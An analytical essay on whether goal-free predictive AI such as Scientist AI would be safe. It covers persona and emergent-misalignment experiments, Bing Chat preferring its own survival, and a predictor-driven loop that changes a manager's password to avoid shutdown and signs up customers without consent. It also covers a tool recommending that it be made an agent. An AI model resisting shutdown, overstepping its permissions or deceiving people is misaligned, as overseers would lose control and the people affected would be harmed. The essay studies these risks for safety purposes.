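The 2026 paper also gives a mathematical version of this property. Roughly, whenever possible futures can be swapped without changing the past or the prior probabilities, training must treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the system's forecast influences which way it goes. Swapping up and down changes nothing else about this world. A predictor that pushed the number towards 5 from above and below would violate the symmetry, because its swapped counterpart would push the number towards −5.

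However, a predictor that pushed the number towards 0 would pass, because 0 is its own mirror image. The symmetry therefore prevents steering towards some outcomes but not towards others. How much protection it gives depends on how many such swaps exist, which Bengio and colleagues don't analyse. They also admit that the mathematical version is hard to test from a system's behaviour, and that they still need to work out exactly how it relates to the plain-language rule. The plain-language rule is easier to check, since an auditor can read the training code and see what it rewards.

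### The guardrail

The last safeguard operates when somebody uses the system. The designers describe a harmful event in plain language, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. Before releasing an answer, ordinary code uses the predictor to estimate how likely the event is with and without the release. If releasing the answer would raise the risk too much, the code withholds it.

The guardrail measures risk in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of harm. Suppose the predictor estimates that probability at 1 in 1,000 if the system stays silent and 2 in 1,000 if it answers. Answering would raise the log-odds by about 0.69. If the designers allow only a rise of less than 0.1, or about a tenth more in the odds, the system stays silent.

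The guardrail's criteria do concern consequences, but they are in code that people can inspect, and they play no part in training the predictor. Relying on the guardrail also means assuming that giving no answer is safe. That is reasonable for most questions, but not if the user is a doctor with a patient in an emergency, and Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the predictor, which is trained toward a single target. But the guardrail does involve a trade-off between safety and usefulness, because a stricter limit will also withhold more of the useful answers.

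### The safety bound

Since the guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, a bad predictor could let harmful answers through. The 2026 paper calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a set limit over the whole period of use. Its main theorem is:

Probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

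Training starts from a network filled with random numbers, so many different predictors are possible. Bengio and colleagues sort them into bands by training error, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. C_bad is a limit on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous share within a band.

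Suppose at most one in a billion predictors in any band is dangerous, and training makes dangerous predictors at most 1,000 times as common within their band as they would otherwise be. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most 1,000 × 1/1,000,000,000, or one in a million.

The bound holds because, after training, the share of dangerous predictors in each band is at most C_bad times what it was before, and so at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is a weighted average of these shares, so it can't exceed C_bad × R_shell either. The same reasoning applies at every step of training, so the bound also covers a partly trained predictor.

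Training is supposed to make predictors more accurate, so they are sorted into bands by training error, and moving from an inaccurate band to an accurate one doesn't increase C_bad. C_bad increases only when training favours dangerous predictors over harmless ones with about the same training error.

The theorem would be true but useless if the two numbers were large. If R_shell stayed at one in a billion but C_bad were a billion, the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing because every probability is at most 1. The safety case therefore depends on arguments that both numbers are small.

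### Why the two numbers might be small

The argument about R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To severely harm 100 healthy users, the chatbot might need to send each of them 100 harmful replies, and the predictor would have to approve all 10,000. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. Bengio similarly argues that agentic predictors in general occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors.

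The result in this example depends mostly on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose instead that a single misconception, such as that flattery is harmless, causes all 10,000 errors. One predictor in 100 might then make every one of them, and with C_bad at 1,000 the bound would be 10, which is too high to be informative. Bengio and colleagues present the calculation only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. They also acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if a network can vary in ways that produce harmful errors without much effect on its training error.

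The argument that C_bad is small rests on consequence invariance. Training never receives a signal about which predictors would cause harm, so it can favour dangerous ones only by accident. This is a good reason to expect C_bad to be far smaller than it would be under reinforcement learning. But an accidental bias could still be large. Among equally accurate networks, training tends to find those that are easy to learn, and nobody knows whether a network that misjudges certain harms is easier to learn than one that judges them correctly.

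Neither number can be calculated directly. Researchers could try to refute a proposed value of R_shell by searching for dangerous predictors with similar training errors. Finding many would show the value was too low, but finding none would prove little, because the search might have missed them. For C_bad, Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether quantities that training uses, such as the size of its adjustments, help identify stand-ins for dangerous predictors. If they do, training could be favouring dangerous predictors without anyone intending it.

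### What is proved and what is assumed

| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved from the paper's definitions |
| The risk is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, provided that some finite C_bad exists |
| Unjustified confidence becomes rare with enough training | Proved, provided that the predictor converges on the posterior |
| R_shell is small | Argued, but not established for any specific harm |
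| C_bad is small | Argued from consequence invariance |
| "X is true" comes to mean what people mean by it | Assumed, and open to testing |
| The exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail | Assumed, and in need of checking for each use |

The last assumption may not hold, because the guardrail checks each answer separately. Ten answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.09 would all stay under a limit of 0.1. If their effects add up, the total increase is 0.9, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.5. Designers would need to limit the total increase over the whole period of use and divide that limit among the answers.

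The paper offers a fallback argument that does not involve C_bad, for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. If the predictor converges on the posterior, and the posterior is safe with the guardrail in place, then the predictor becomes safe in the limit of unlimited training. But real training is finite, and the argument gives no assurance about a predictor that has not yet converged.

So the theorem doesn't prove that Scientist AI would be safe. It reduces the vague worry that a system might have dangerous aims to two quantities that researchers can argue about and partly test. That is useful progress for the conditional claim, but nobody has measured either quantity, so how much confidence the theorem justifies depends on one's estimates of them.

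### Risks outside the argument

The safety argument covers the danger that the predictor itself is misaligned, but not the danger that people use an honest predictor to do harm. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues gave as examples designing bioweapons and writing propaganda tailored to sway an election. They proposed having a second copy of the system screen questions and answers, but said technical measures would not be enough without laws and international treaties.

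The argument also doesn't cover honest mistakes, because the theorem defines harm by the posterior rather than by what would actually happen. If the data contain no evidence that a chemical is toxic, the predictor can recommend it and still count as safe. Other cases the argument doesn't cover are data that somebody has selected to make the posterior itself harmful, questions designed to trick the system, and several predictors that interact.

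The guarantees also don't cover any agent that developers build around the predictor, though Bengio has since begun work on an agentic version meant to keep the guarantees.

Most of these exclusions barely weaken the conditional claim, which doesn't cover misuse or agents anyway. Honest mistakes are a harder case, because a person harmed by bad advice may not care whether the adviser had a goal. Still, isolated mistakes are less likely than a determined opponent to cause a catastrophe. The exclusions matter much more to anyone who hopes that inventing a safe predictor would be enough to make the world safe.

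### What exists so far

Scientist AI is still mainly a design. The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves tests of its assumptions to future work. It suggests, for example, checking whether a system answers consistently when researchers paraphrase or translate a question, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X" on subjects where its data contained almost only claims. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had tried the proposed methods for approximating a posterior over theories only in narrow domains, with theories short enough for fairly small networks to generate. Nobody yet knows how well the methods would work at the scale of a leading language model.

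LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and had not decided what its final product would be, as Patriquin reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026). Its immediate aim was to build a guardrail that other companies could attach to their existing models. In 2025, it planned to make this first guardrail by further training an existing leading model to generate explanations.

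Such a guardrail might well be useful, but the safety bound wouldn't apply to it. The 2026 argument requires a predictor that starts from random numbers and sees only contextualized data, whereas an existing model has already learned to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues still think that training an existing language model further with the new method could provide evidence about whether their approach improves safety and reasoning. Success would support the design, but not the claim that C_bad and R_shell are small for a predictor trained from scratch.

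### Objections from outside

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on LessWrong, argues, among other criticisms of the 2025 proposal, that a truthful answer can be dangerous. Someone who asks how to cure cancer might receive a list of steps that includes building an AI agent to do the research. This could happen without the predictor having goals, so the objection counts against the conditional claim only if giving the answer amounts to acting against human interests. The guardrail is supposed to catch such answers, but it can do so only if the predictor identifies the agent as dangerous and the designers' description of harm covers what the agent would do.

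The post also argues that developers probably can't do without human text, and that training on it brings back a system that can play a malicious character. Contextualization is meant to prevent this, because the predictor would learn that people wrote such things and would have to explain why. This is a sensible answer in principle, but the objection will keep some force until somebody trains a large network this way and tests whether it keeps the two kinds of statement apart.

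The post's other main objection is that a system can't work out what causes what by observation alone. Ice cream sales and drownings rise together because hot weather increases both, but a system couldn't tell this from records of the two figures alone. Scientists usually settle such questions by intervening, and the post argues that an AI that can't intervene will always lag behind one that can. A commenter replied that some assumptions are easy to come by, such as that causes precede effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The author answered that a system relying on what people have already written would be an index of human knowledge rather than a scientist.

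Under the 2025 proposal, the system would suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between competing theories, people would carry them out, and the results would become part of the data for the next round. The system would not have to learn only from observation, but it would have to wait for people to do the work. Waiting could make Scientist AI slower, and therefore less competitive, than an agent that runs its own experiments, but it would not make the design less safe.

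## Whether a predictor stays safe when it can simulate agents

Most text comes from people who wanted something, and much of it describes other people who want things. A system that predicts this text well has to predict goal-directed behaviour, even if it has no goals itself. Its output may then do the same damage as an agent's.

There are three ways this could happen:

- The predictor imitates a character, and what it writes serves the character's aims.
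- The predictor forecasts what a future misaligned AI would write, and people act on the text.
- A user builds a loop that keeps asking the predictor which action would best achieve a goal, and carries out the answer.

### Why predicting text requires modelling goals

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from a version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, trained only to predict text. In a short story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, not knowing that he has wanted the same job for months. In the finished story, David puts his own ambitions first and gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, a model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda believes.

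Modelling the characters and the author is probably not enough either. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that what people write depends heavily on their surroundings. They expect a capable model to represent the world in which a text was written, with the most detail near the writer.

*Simulators*, a 2022 post by a writer called Janus, gives an influential account of how a system could do all this without having goals. It compares a language model to the laws of physics, which govern both rocks and people without having people's aims. Janus calls the model a simulator, and calls the characters and other things in its text simulacra. The post's "prediction orthogonality thesis" holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goal, and with any level of skill up to the model's own limit.

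Janus argues that a language model does not have the goal of predicting text correctly. An agent with that goal would try to make text easier to predict, to improve itself and to avoid being switched off. Training doesn't encourage a language model to do any of this, just as it wouldn't encourage a predictor of past rainfall to, because the text the model has to predict already exists. The model will also write a villain's downfall as readily as a villain's triumph, because both are common in stories.

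Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, use the game of twenty questions to illustrate how a simulator differs from a person. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player gives up and regenerates the chatbot's final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, always one that fits its earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot's character works the same way. Many characters remain possible, and the conversation gradually narrows them down. On this view, a chatbot that a user provokes into making threats is playing an unpleasant character, and its threats are not evidence of a hidden agenda.

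The paper mentions a loophole in the game. A chatbot that writes private notes before it answers could record an object at the start and keep to it. Many current models write such notes, and they could record a plan there just as easily.

### When a character's aims steer the output

In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat told a user that, if it had to choose, it would probably put its own survival before the user's. On the role-play account, the model could produce this reply without a survival drive, because people in its training text talk about wanting to live, and so do the machines in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films. A model that has learned these patterns may well continue a conversation about a threatened AI by having the AI fight back.

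If a chatbot can send email or use a bank account, its actions have real effects even when it is only playing a role. Shanahan and colleagues remark that someone who sent real money because of a chatbot would get little comfort from learning that it was role-playing. They conclude that a system role-playing a survival instinct could do at least as much harm as a person under severe threat.

One weakness of simulated characters as schemers is that they don't last. *Simulators* notes that a character can disappear as soon as the scene changes, and that the model will just as readily simulate someone with the opposite goal. This makes a long scheme unlikely in a conversation that keeps changing subject. But a scaffold that puts the same role and task into the prompt at every step can keep a character going until the task is done.

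An investigator may also be able to catch a deceptive character by its inconsistency. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model prompted to play a dealer who sells cars for more than they are worth. The dealer has to lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only its age, so an investigator who plays both buyers in separate conversations will hear two different stories. This works only if the investigator knows which lie to look for.

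### Experiments on personas

Shanahan and colleagues were describing raw language models, and said it was unclear how far their account would still apply after further training. Marks and colleagues propose that it largely does. In their view, a model learns to imitate a huge range of characters, or personas, as it learns to predict text. Further training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

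Some of the best evidence comes from training with unexpected side effects. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write code with security flaws in reply to simple programming requests. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain that slipping flaws into somebody's program is what a malicious character would do, so the training made the Assistant more like a malicious character in general.

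A comparison supports their explanation. When researchers trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flaws, the model did not become broadly malicious. The code was the same in both cases, so the difference came from what it implied about the character who wrote it.

Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for these characters inside versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had begun to behave maliciously after narrow training of this kind. They found a pattern of internal activity that was also strong when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. The model behaved worse when they strengthened this pattern and better when they suppressed it. Tice and colleagues (2026) instead changed the text from which a model first learns. The finished assistant behaved worse when they added more descriptions of badly behaved AI and better when they added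 more descriptions of well-behaved AI.

Researchers started a sentence in Claude Opus 4's private reasoning about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and let the model finish it. The model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's training rewarded an interest in paperclips, but a machine that wants to make them is a common example in writing about AI takeover. The model seems to have picked a goal that suited the kind of character the sentence implied.

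This is a problem for the claim that a system without goals would be safe. These models had learned to imitate characters who want to hurt people or make paperclips, even though nobody rewarded the models for wanting those things. A small change in training or a few words in the prompt was enough to make them play such a character.

#### A test with a coin

An accurate predictor should assign equal probability to heads and tails on a fair coin toss, and Marks and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 does. They had the model continue a user's message that broke off just before the result of a coin toss, which would decide which of two tasks the model would do. In one version, heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a total of seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to calculate how much poison to put in a city's water supply to do the most harm.

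The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. To check that this was not a quirk of one message, the researchers paired each of five tasks that the model prefers with each of five that it tends to avoid, and used each pair twice, with heads and tails swapped. Across these 50 messages, the model put substantially more probability on the result that led to the task it preferred. The raw model from which Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually gave each result a probability of about 50%.

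The raw model behaved as the simulator account predicts. After further training, the Assistant's preferences affected a forecast about something else, in text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. A more mundane explanation may be that further training made the model less likely to write any text that leads towards an unwelcome task, but even then its forecasts are no longer neutral. The bias did no harm here because no real coin was involved, but a similar bias in a forecast that people relied on could be serious. Evidence that raw models are neutral would not rule out such a bias after further training.

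#### Whether the character is the only source of goals

If all of an assistant's goals belong to the Assistant character, developers can make the system safe by giving that character good intentions. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether all the goals do belong to the character, and they describe a range of views. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is like an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop at any time.

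They also describe a possibility in between. If developers train a system to keep users engaged, it might learn a simple mechanism that switches between characters until it finds one the user likes. The system as a whole would then behave as though it wanted to keep the user talking, even if none of the characters did.

The evidence so far counts somewhat against the idea that a language model has goals of its own, separate from those of the characters it simulates. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as a line in a data file and continued the file, as a base model might, rather than writing a poem or pursuing some purpose of its own. On the other hand, reinforcement learning has produced networks that play chess and Go at a superhuman level without learning from any human games, so their goals can't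 have come from imitating people. Marks and colleagues therefore think that much more reinforcement learning could give language models goals that belong to no character, although they didn't find their character-based account any less useful during 2025, when such training grew a great deal.

### Forecasting what a misaligned AI would write

Hubinger and colleagues consider a danger that would remain even if a model were a perfect predictor with no leaks of this kind. They treat a prompt as a condition, meaning that the model works out what sort of world would contain that text and then predicts what would come next in that world. If the prompt is the title page of a brilliant research paper, the model has to infer who would have written it.

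Their example is a record of an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, the most likely players would have been two outstanding people. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game was almost certainly played by a computer. Similarly, as AI improves, a model asked for exceptionally good work becomes more likely to predict the output of an AI. If the most likely author is a misaligned AI that wants to manipulate its readers, the model's best prediction is manipulative text.

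Some invented numbers show how the request itself can create the danger. Suppose a user asks for a complete solution to the problem of making AI safe. Of all the documents the model considers possible, one in 1,000 comes from a manipulative AI and the rest come from people. A person's document has a one in a million chance of looking like a complete solution, and the AI's has a one in a hundred chance. Given that the document does look like one, the probability that the AI wrote it is:

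(0.001 × 0.01) / (0.001 × 0.01 + 0.999 × 0.000001) = 0.91

If the user had asked for a competent essay, which a person and an AI were equally likely to produce, the probability would have stayed at 0.1%. The model only has to give some probability to the manipulative AI's existence. That AI doesn't have to be real or appear in the training data. The model doesn't have to be superintelligent either, since a mediocre imitation of a master manipulator could still do damage. Hubinger and colleagues compare using such a model to taking advice from a person doing their best to act like a malicious superintelligence.

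They suggest asking the model only for text that people would write in a world without powerful AI. Labelling the training text with true dates and sources might help, because a user could then specify more exactly which document the model should predict. But the method works best for requests that people could plausibly fulfil. The further a request goes beyond human ability, the more likely that the best explanation for the document is something other than a human author.

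Asking a model to forecast future research on AI safety is also dangerous if misaligned AI is likely in the future. The forecast is probably safe if misaligned AI is unlikely, but then there is less need for it. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that using predictors in this way does not reduce the overall risk unless somebody solves this problem.

How far this applies to real models is uncertain. Hubinger and colleagues guessed that the models of their time did not forecast the future, and mostly wrote what somebody at the time would write under a future date. They found that one version of GPT-3.5 often judged a newspaper article to be fake if its date was after 2022, though it had accepted the same article with an earlier date. Such a model would be less likely to imitate a future AI. But AI systems now write a good deal of the text on the internet, so a model can predict an AI's words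 without forecasting the future. Even in 2023, GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI and credited it at the end to "an AI writer".

### Treating goals as evidence to explain

A common and correct reply to these worries is that a system can predict a schemer without wanting what the schemer wants. A fraud investigator, for example, can work out a con artist's next move without becoming a con artist. But this doesn't help much with a language model, because it writes the con artist's letter instead of reporting what the letter would say. If the prediction is good enough, the letter will work on its reader as the con artist's own would.

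Scientist AI would avoid this by treating an expressed goal as a fact about the speaker to be explained, and by judging separately whether the speaker's claims are true. If asked about the con artist's letter, it could give a 2% probability that the investment described there exists. The con artist's skill with words affects a probability much less than it affects a letter.

The same approach would help with the supposed solution to AI safety. Suppose that a manipulative AI's solutions work 5% of the time and people's work 50% of the time. With a 91% chance that the AI is the author, the probability that the solution works is:

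0.91 × 0.05 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.09

A language model would write the persuasive document. An honest predictor shown the document would say that it probably doesn't work, partly because its author might be manipulative.

Bengio and colleagues make a similar argument about their own design. The Bayesian posterior they want the predictor to match may include "latent models of malicious agents without being one". If the best explanation of the data involves a malicious agent, users should be able to find that agent by asking the system to explain the data. The predictor would also predict harm from the agent, so the guardrail would become more cautious. However, a malicious process hidden in the network could give innocent explanations and then underestimate harm when it matters. Bengio and colleagues count this as a departure from the posterior, so its probability depends on the two unmeasured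 quantities in their safety bound.

The protection also depends on what people ask. Scientist AI could estimate what a particular person would say, as well as what is true. Somebody could still get the letter by asking how likely the con artist is to use each possible next word, picking a likely one, and repeating. The guardrail might stop this if it identified the letter as harmful. Without the guardrail, people could use even a very honest predictor to produce good imitations.

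### How a loop turns a predictor into an agent

The same trick of asking, choosing and repeating can turn a predictor into a system that acts. Suppose a user wants a newsletter to have at least 10,000 subscribers by June, and writes a short program:

1. For each possible action, ask the predictor how likely the newsletter is to reach 10,000 subscribers if the program takes that action.
2. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
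3. Add the result to the next question, and repeat.

The predictor gives these answers:

| Action | At least 10,000 subscribers | Fewer than 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish better articles | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Buy advertisements | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Sign up every past customer without asking | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The program signs up the customers. Its goal of a large newsletter comes from the question and the rule that picks the highest number, not from the predictor. If the user instead asks how likely the newsletter is to have fewer than 10,000 subscribers, the same predictor gives the figures in the last column, and the program publishes better articles because that option attracts the fewest people. If the user deletes step 2 and simply reads the table, the system is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, and a person can decide that signing people up without asking is a bad idea.

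Now suppose that customers complain and a manager decides to switch the program off. In the next round, the predictor gives a 25% chance of success if the program apologises and removes the names, 30% if it does nothing, and 85% if it changes the manager's password. The program changes the password. It resists shutdown for the same reason as Russell's coffee-fetching robot, even though its predictor has no goal of staying on. The predictor only had to estimate correctly that the program would attract fewer subscribers if it were switched off. A more accurate predictor would make the program better at finding such actions.

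The loop can only choose from the actions it is given, but a language model can supply those too, including ones the user would never have thought of.

The wording of the question also matters. If the program asks whether the website's counter will show 10,000 subscribers, the predictor might give a probability of 0.99 for a plan to create fake accounts. Hubinger and colleagues describe a system that always picks the action predicted to produce the most happy people but can predict only what cameras will show. It could easily choose an action that only makes people look happy on camera. They therefore distinguish planning directly with a predictor from using it for other work, and consider direct planning unsafe without access to what the model knows beyond its camera predictions.

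A careful user could add a guardrail like Scientist AI's, which would reject any action to which the predictor assigns too high a probability of serious harm. Bengio and colleagues would also allow such a system to search databases or run simulations, provided that any trained component choosing the tools is rewarded in training only for making the predictor more accurate. An auditor of the newsletter program would find its goal in the first line, which is an advantage over a goal hidden in a trained network. The same openness lets a user delete the guardrail if it is inconvenient.

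### Which system has no goals

The newsletter program has a goal, so it doesn't refute the claim that AI systems without goals would be safe. The program is a few lines of code added to a predictor that does nearly all the difficult work, but the claim could be true of the predictor without showing that the program is safe.

The imitation of a misaligned AI is a better counterexample to the claim that a model without goals is safe, since it requires no loop and no user with bad intentions. A person asks an ambitious question, a model with no goals predicts what a manipulative AI would answer, and the person follows the advice, even though that AI may never exist. If the imagined author's goals counted as the system's own, hardly any system that writes fluent human text would count as having no goals, and the claim would not apply to language models. The claim is much more plausible for a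 predictor that only estimates whether statements are true, provided that its training works as intended and people ask it about the world rather than about what somebody would say.

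## Other ways a system without goals could do harm

Even a predictor that only estimates whether statements are true can change what becomes true, because people act on its answers. It could also give them a plan with a danger they can't recognize, or have a goal that its developers never noticed. People can also use an accurate predictor that has no goals to do great harm.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

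Suppose an AI system publishes its estimate of the chance of a run on a certain bank. If the published figure is below 50%, customers stay calm and the chance of a run is 2%. If it is above 50%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 90%. Either 2% or 90% would therefore be an accurate estimate, so the system can't choose between them on accuracy alone, yet the choice largely determines whether the bank survives.

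The way developers score the system might accidentally determine which prediction it publishes. A common penalty is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, counted as 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't. For an accurate prediction *p*, the average penalty is *p* × (1 − *p*), which is about 0.02 for the 2% prediction and 0.09 for the 90% one. If developers trained the system on what happened after it published, they would push it towards the 2% prediction, and so towards calm. But if panic made a run 99% likely, the average penalty for predicting 99% would be only 0.01, and the same training would push the system towards causing runs.

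People usually want a warning to be the opposite of a self-fulfilling prediction. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks an oracle about future risks hopes its predictions will prove false because people heeded them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a design called the counterfactual oracle. They assumed the worst about it: that it is superintelligent, cares only about its reward, and knows of some answer that would persuade its users to set it free. Usually, people switch the oracle off with no reward and then read its answer. Occasionally, at random, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy:

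Reward = *I* × accuracy score, where *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it

The oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by frightening customers or charming users. Its best strategy is to report how likely a bank run would be if nobody saw the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If a prediction was published, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company on course to earn 6 would therefore earn 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions stayed hidden, but not when people read them. For that company, a published prediction of 10.5 would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but the training did not steer the network towards it.

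Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who asks a question intends to read the answer, so an answer that assumes nobody will read it describes the wrong world. The error is slight, but it may do harm. For example, if the chance of a run is 60% when nobody publishes anything, the counterfactual oracle reports 60%. Customers then see a figure above 50%, and the chance rises to 90%. The answer can therefore start a run even though the design removes any motive for the oracle to start one.

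Bengio and colleagues handle the problem differently in their 2026 paper. Their predictor estimates how likely a run would be if the system published 10%, if it published 70%, and so on. Each of these questions has a single right answer, 2% for the first and 90% for the second, so the predictor has nothing to choose. The scaffold then looks for figures that would still be accurate after publication, and finds 2% and 90%. It picks between them using a rule that people have written down and can audit, such as preferring the figure with less predicted harm, which here is 2%.

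In some cases no figure stays accurate once it is published. Suppose that publishing a figure above 50% prompts the central bank to step in, which cuts the chance of a run to 10%, while publishing a lower figure leaves the chance at 80%. One option Bengio and colleagues give is to publish the figure with the smallest mismatch. Here that is a figure just below 50%, which would be about 30 points too low, while one just above 50% would be about 40 points too high. But publishing the slightly less accurate figure would probably have saved the bank. The guardrail might not help either, since withholding the figure could be just as dangerous.

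The method also needs good estimates of what would follow from answers the system never gives. These are hard to make because events show only what follows from the answer people actually received. Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem.

Heitzig argues that picking one of several accurate answers is an act, and proposes that the oracle instead report a range, which a mathematical rule fixes in advance. In simple cases, the range runs from the probability if the oracle stays silent to the probability one would reach by repeatedly announcing its answer and asking again. If the chance under silence is 60%, the bank's range would be 60% to 90%. Customers who read that range may well panic, even though the oracle has chosen nothing. Heitzig accepts that answers influence people, since people consult an oracle so that its answer will influence a decision.

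Some questions have an easier solution. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) considers predicting the number of Covid-19 cases, which depends on whether a worrying prediction leads to social distancing. An oracle can instead make two predictions, one for the number of cases with distancing and one for the number without it. If published predictions affect cases only through distancing, each has one correct answer, whatever the oracle publishes. This is less useful for the bank, because the customers' reaction to the prediction is the run itself.

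The predictor doesn't favour an outcome under any of these replies, so they answer the objection that prediction secretly requires a goal. But someone still has to decide which predictions to publish, and a careless rule for doing so can ruin a bank even if the predictor has no goal.

### Plans that people cannot check

Karnofsky's tool would produce plans as well as predictions. Yudkowsky (2012) answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that displaying a plan sounds safe only until someone tries to specify the program. The program would have to understand what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, search for a good plan without checking every possible one, and explain the result. Karnofsky had described what each of these parts should do, but nobody knew how to build them at a superhuman level.

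The search is a problem because the system can't check every possible plan. A program can count exactly how many moves a Rubik's Cube solution takes, but by Yudkowsky's account it took about 30 years of research to produce a program that solves every position in at most 20 moves. A system that finds better plans than people can would have to do original research of this kind and write its own code. Its recommendations would then depend on which plans its methods can easily produce, as well as on what the user asked for.

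Users may also be unable to check the plan. Yudkowsky's example is a DNA sequence that supposedly produces a protein that cures cancer. Scientists can test a protein in a laboratory before giving it to anyone, so this example is less worrying than it sounds. A plan to reorganise a country's economy would be much harder to test safely.

Requiring plans that users understand can backfire if the program chooses its explanations by their results. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system reports that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone at no cost, and the prediction was accurate. If the program instead judged explanations only by how good the outcome was, it might tell the patient something false because believing it would lead to a good result.

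In a comment on the reply, Karnofsky proposed a way to avoid this. The program would calculate the best plan and print it by a fixed procedure that doesn't maximise a score. Another fixed procedure would answer questions about the plan's effects. People would study the answers, adjust the program until its plans looked safe, and carry them out by other means. Nothing in this design rewards the program for the patient's reaction, so the design doesn't favour the fatal report.

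Karnofsky had applied the proposal to AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reward-maximising agent. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI can only pursue aims defined by what its sensors register, because nobody can tell how its internal programs represent the outside world. If asked to cure patients, it would plan for its sensors to register cured patients. He also doubted that a superhuman planner could explain itself without considering how people would take its words.

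A predictor that judges statements in plain language would partly avoid the problem with sensors, provided it learns to interpret "the patient is cured" as people do. Karnofsky's fixed procedures therefore work well against manipulative explanations, but less well against a plan with a hidden danger, because people discover only the effects they think to ask about.

Yudkowsky later debated the subject with Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, as the blog Astral Codex Ten recounts. Ngo imagined a planner that works only on hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that it would be somewhat safer, but argued that the danger lies in "the structure of planning", not in whether the system cares about the real world. Anyone could describe the real world to it as a hypothetical, and a plan that would kill its operators in the hypothetical might kill them in reality too.

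The debate's moderator anticipated the natural objection that describing a plan differs from carrying it out. Yudkowsky granted the difference but called the planner "only one line of outer shell command away" from a dangerous agent. That is a good reason to guard such a planner closely, but it doesn't make the planner an agent before somebody adds the line.

How much these arguments weaken the conditional claim depends on what counts as having no goals. A planner that searches for the most effective plan chooses its output by the results the plan would have, so on a strict definition it has a goal. Yudkowsky's argument then mainly counts against the view that an AI is safe because humans take all the actions. It is a weaker objection to a predictor that only estimates the effects of plans people propose.

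### A plan that lets the tool act

Armstrong (2014), in *Tools want to become agents*, argues that a planning tool might recommend that its user turn it into an agent. The best plan for a goal makes good use of the user's resources, and the AI is one of them. For almost any goal, then, the best plan would be to make the AI an agent with that goal.

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system for a plan to shorten its waiting times. The system predicts that waits would fall by 20% if managers followed its weekly advice and by 35% if it ran appointments directly. It ranks plans by the reduction, so it recommends that the hospital let it run appointments. Armstrong's argument depends only on the system comparing the two plans correctly, though the title of his post refers to what tools want.

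The plan could also be less open. Armstrong suggests that it might be a complicated scheme that produces an agent as a side effect, or one that leads people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its recommendations. He adds that the tool might have a motive to hide this, depending on the preferences its programmers gave it, though this applies only to a tool that has preferences.

A commenter objected that a tool is passive by default, and that if someone tells it to complete a limited task and stop, creating an agent would disobey the instruction to stop. Armstrong answered that a system can suggest a plan to build an agent and then stop, as instructed.

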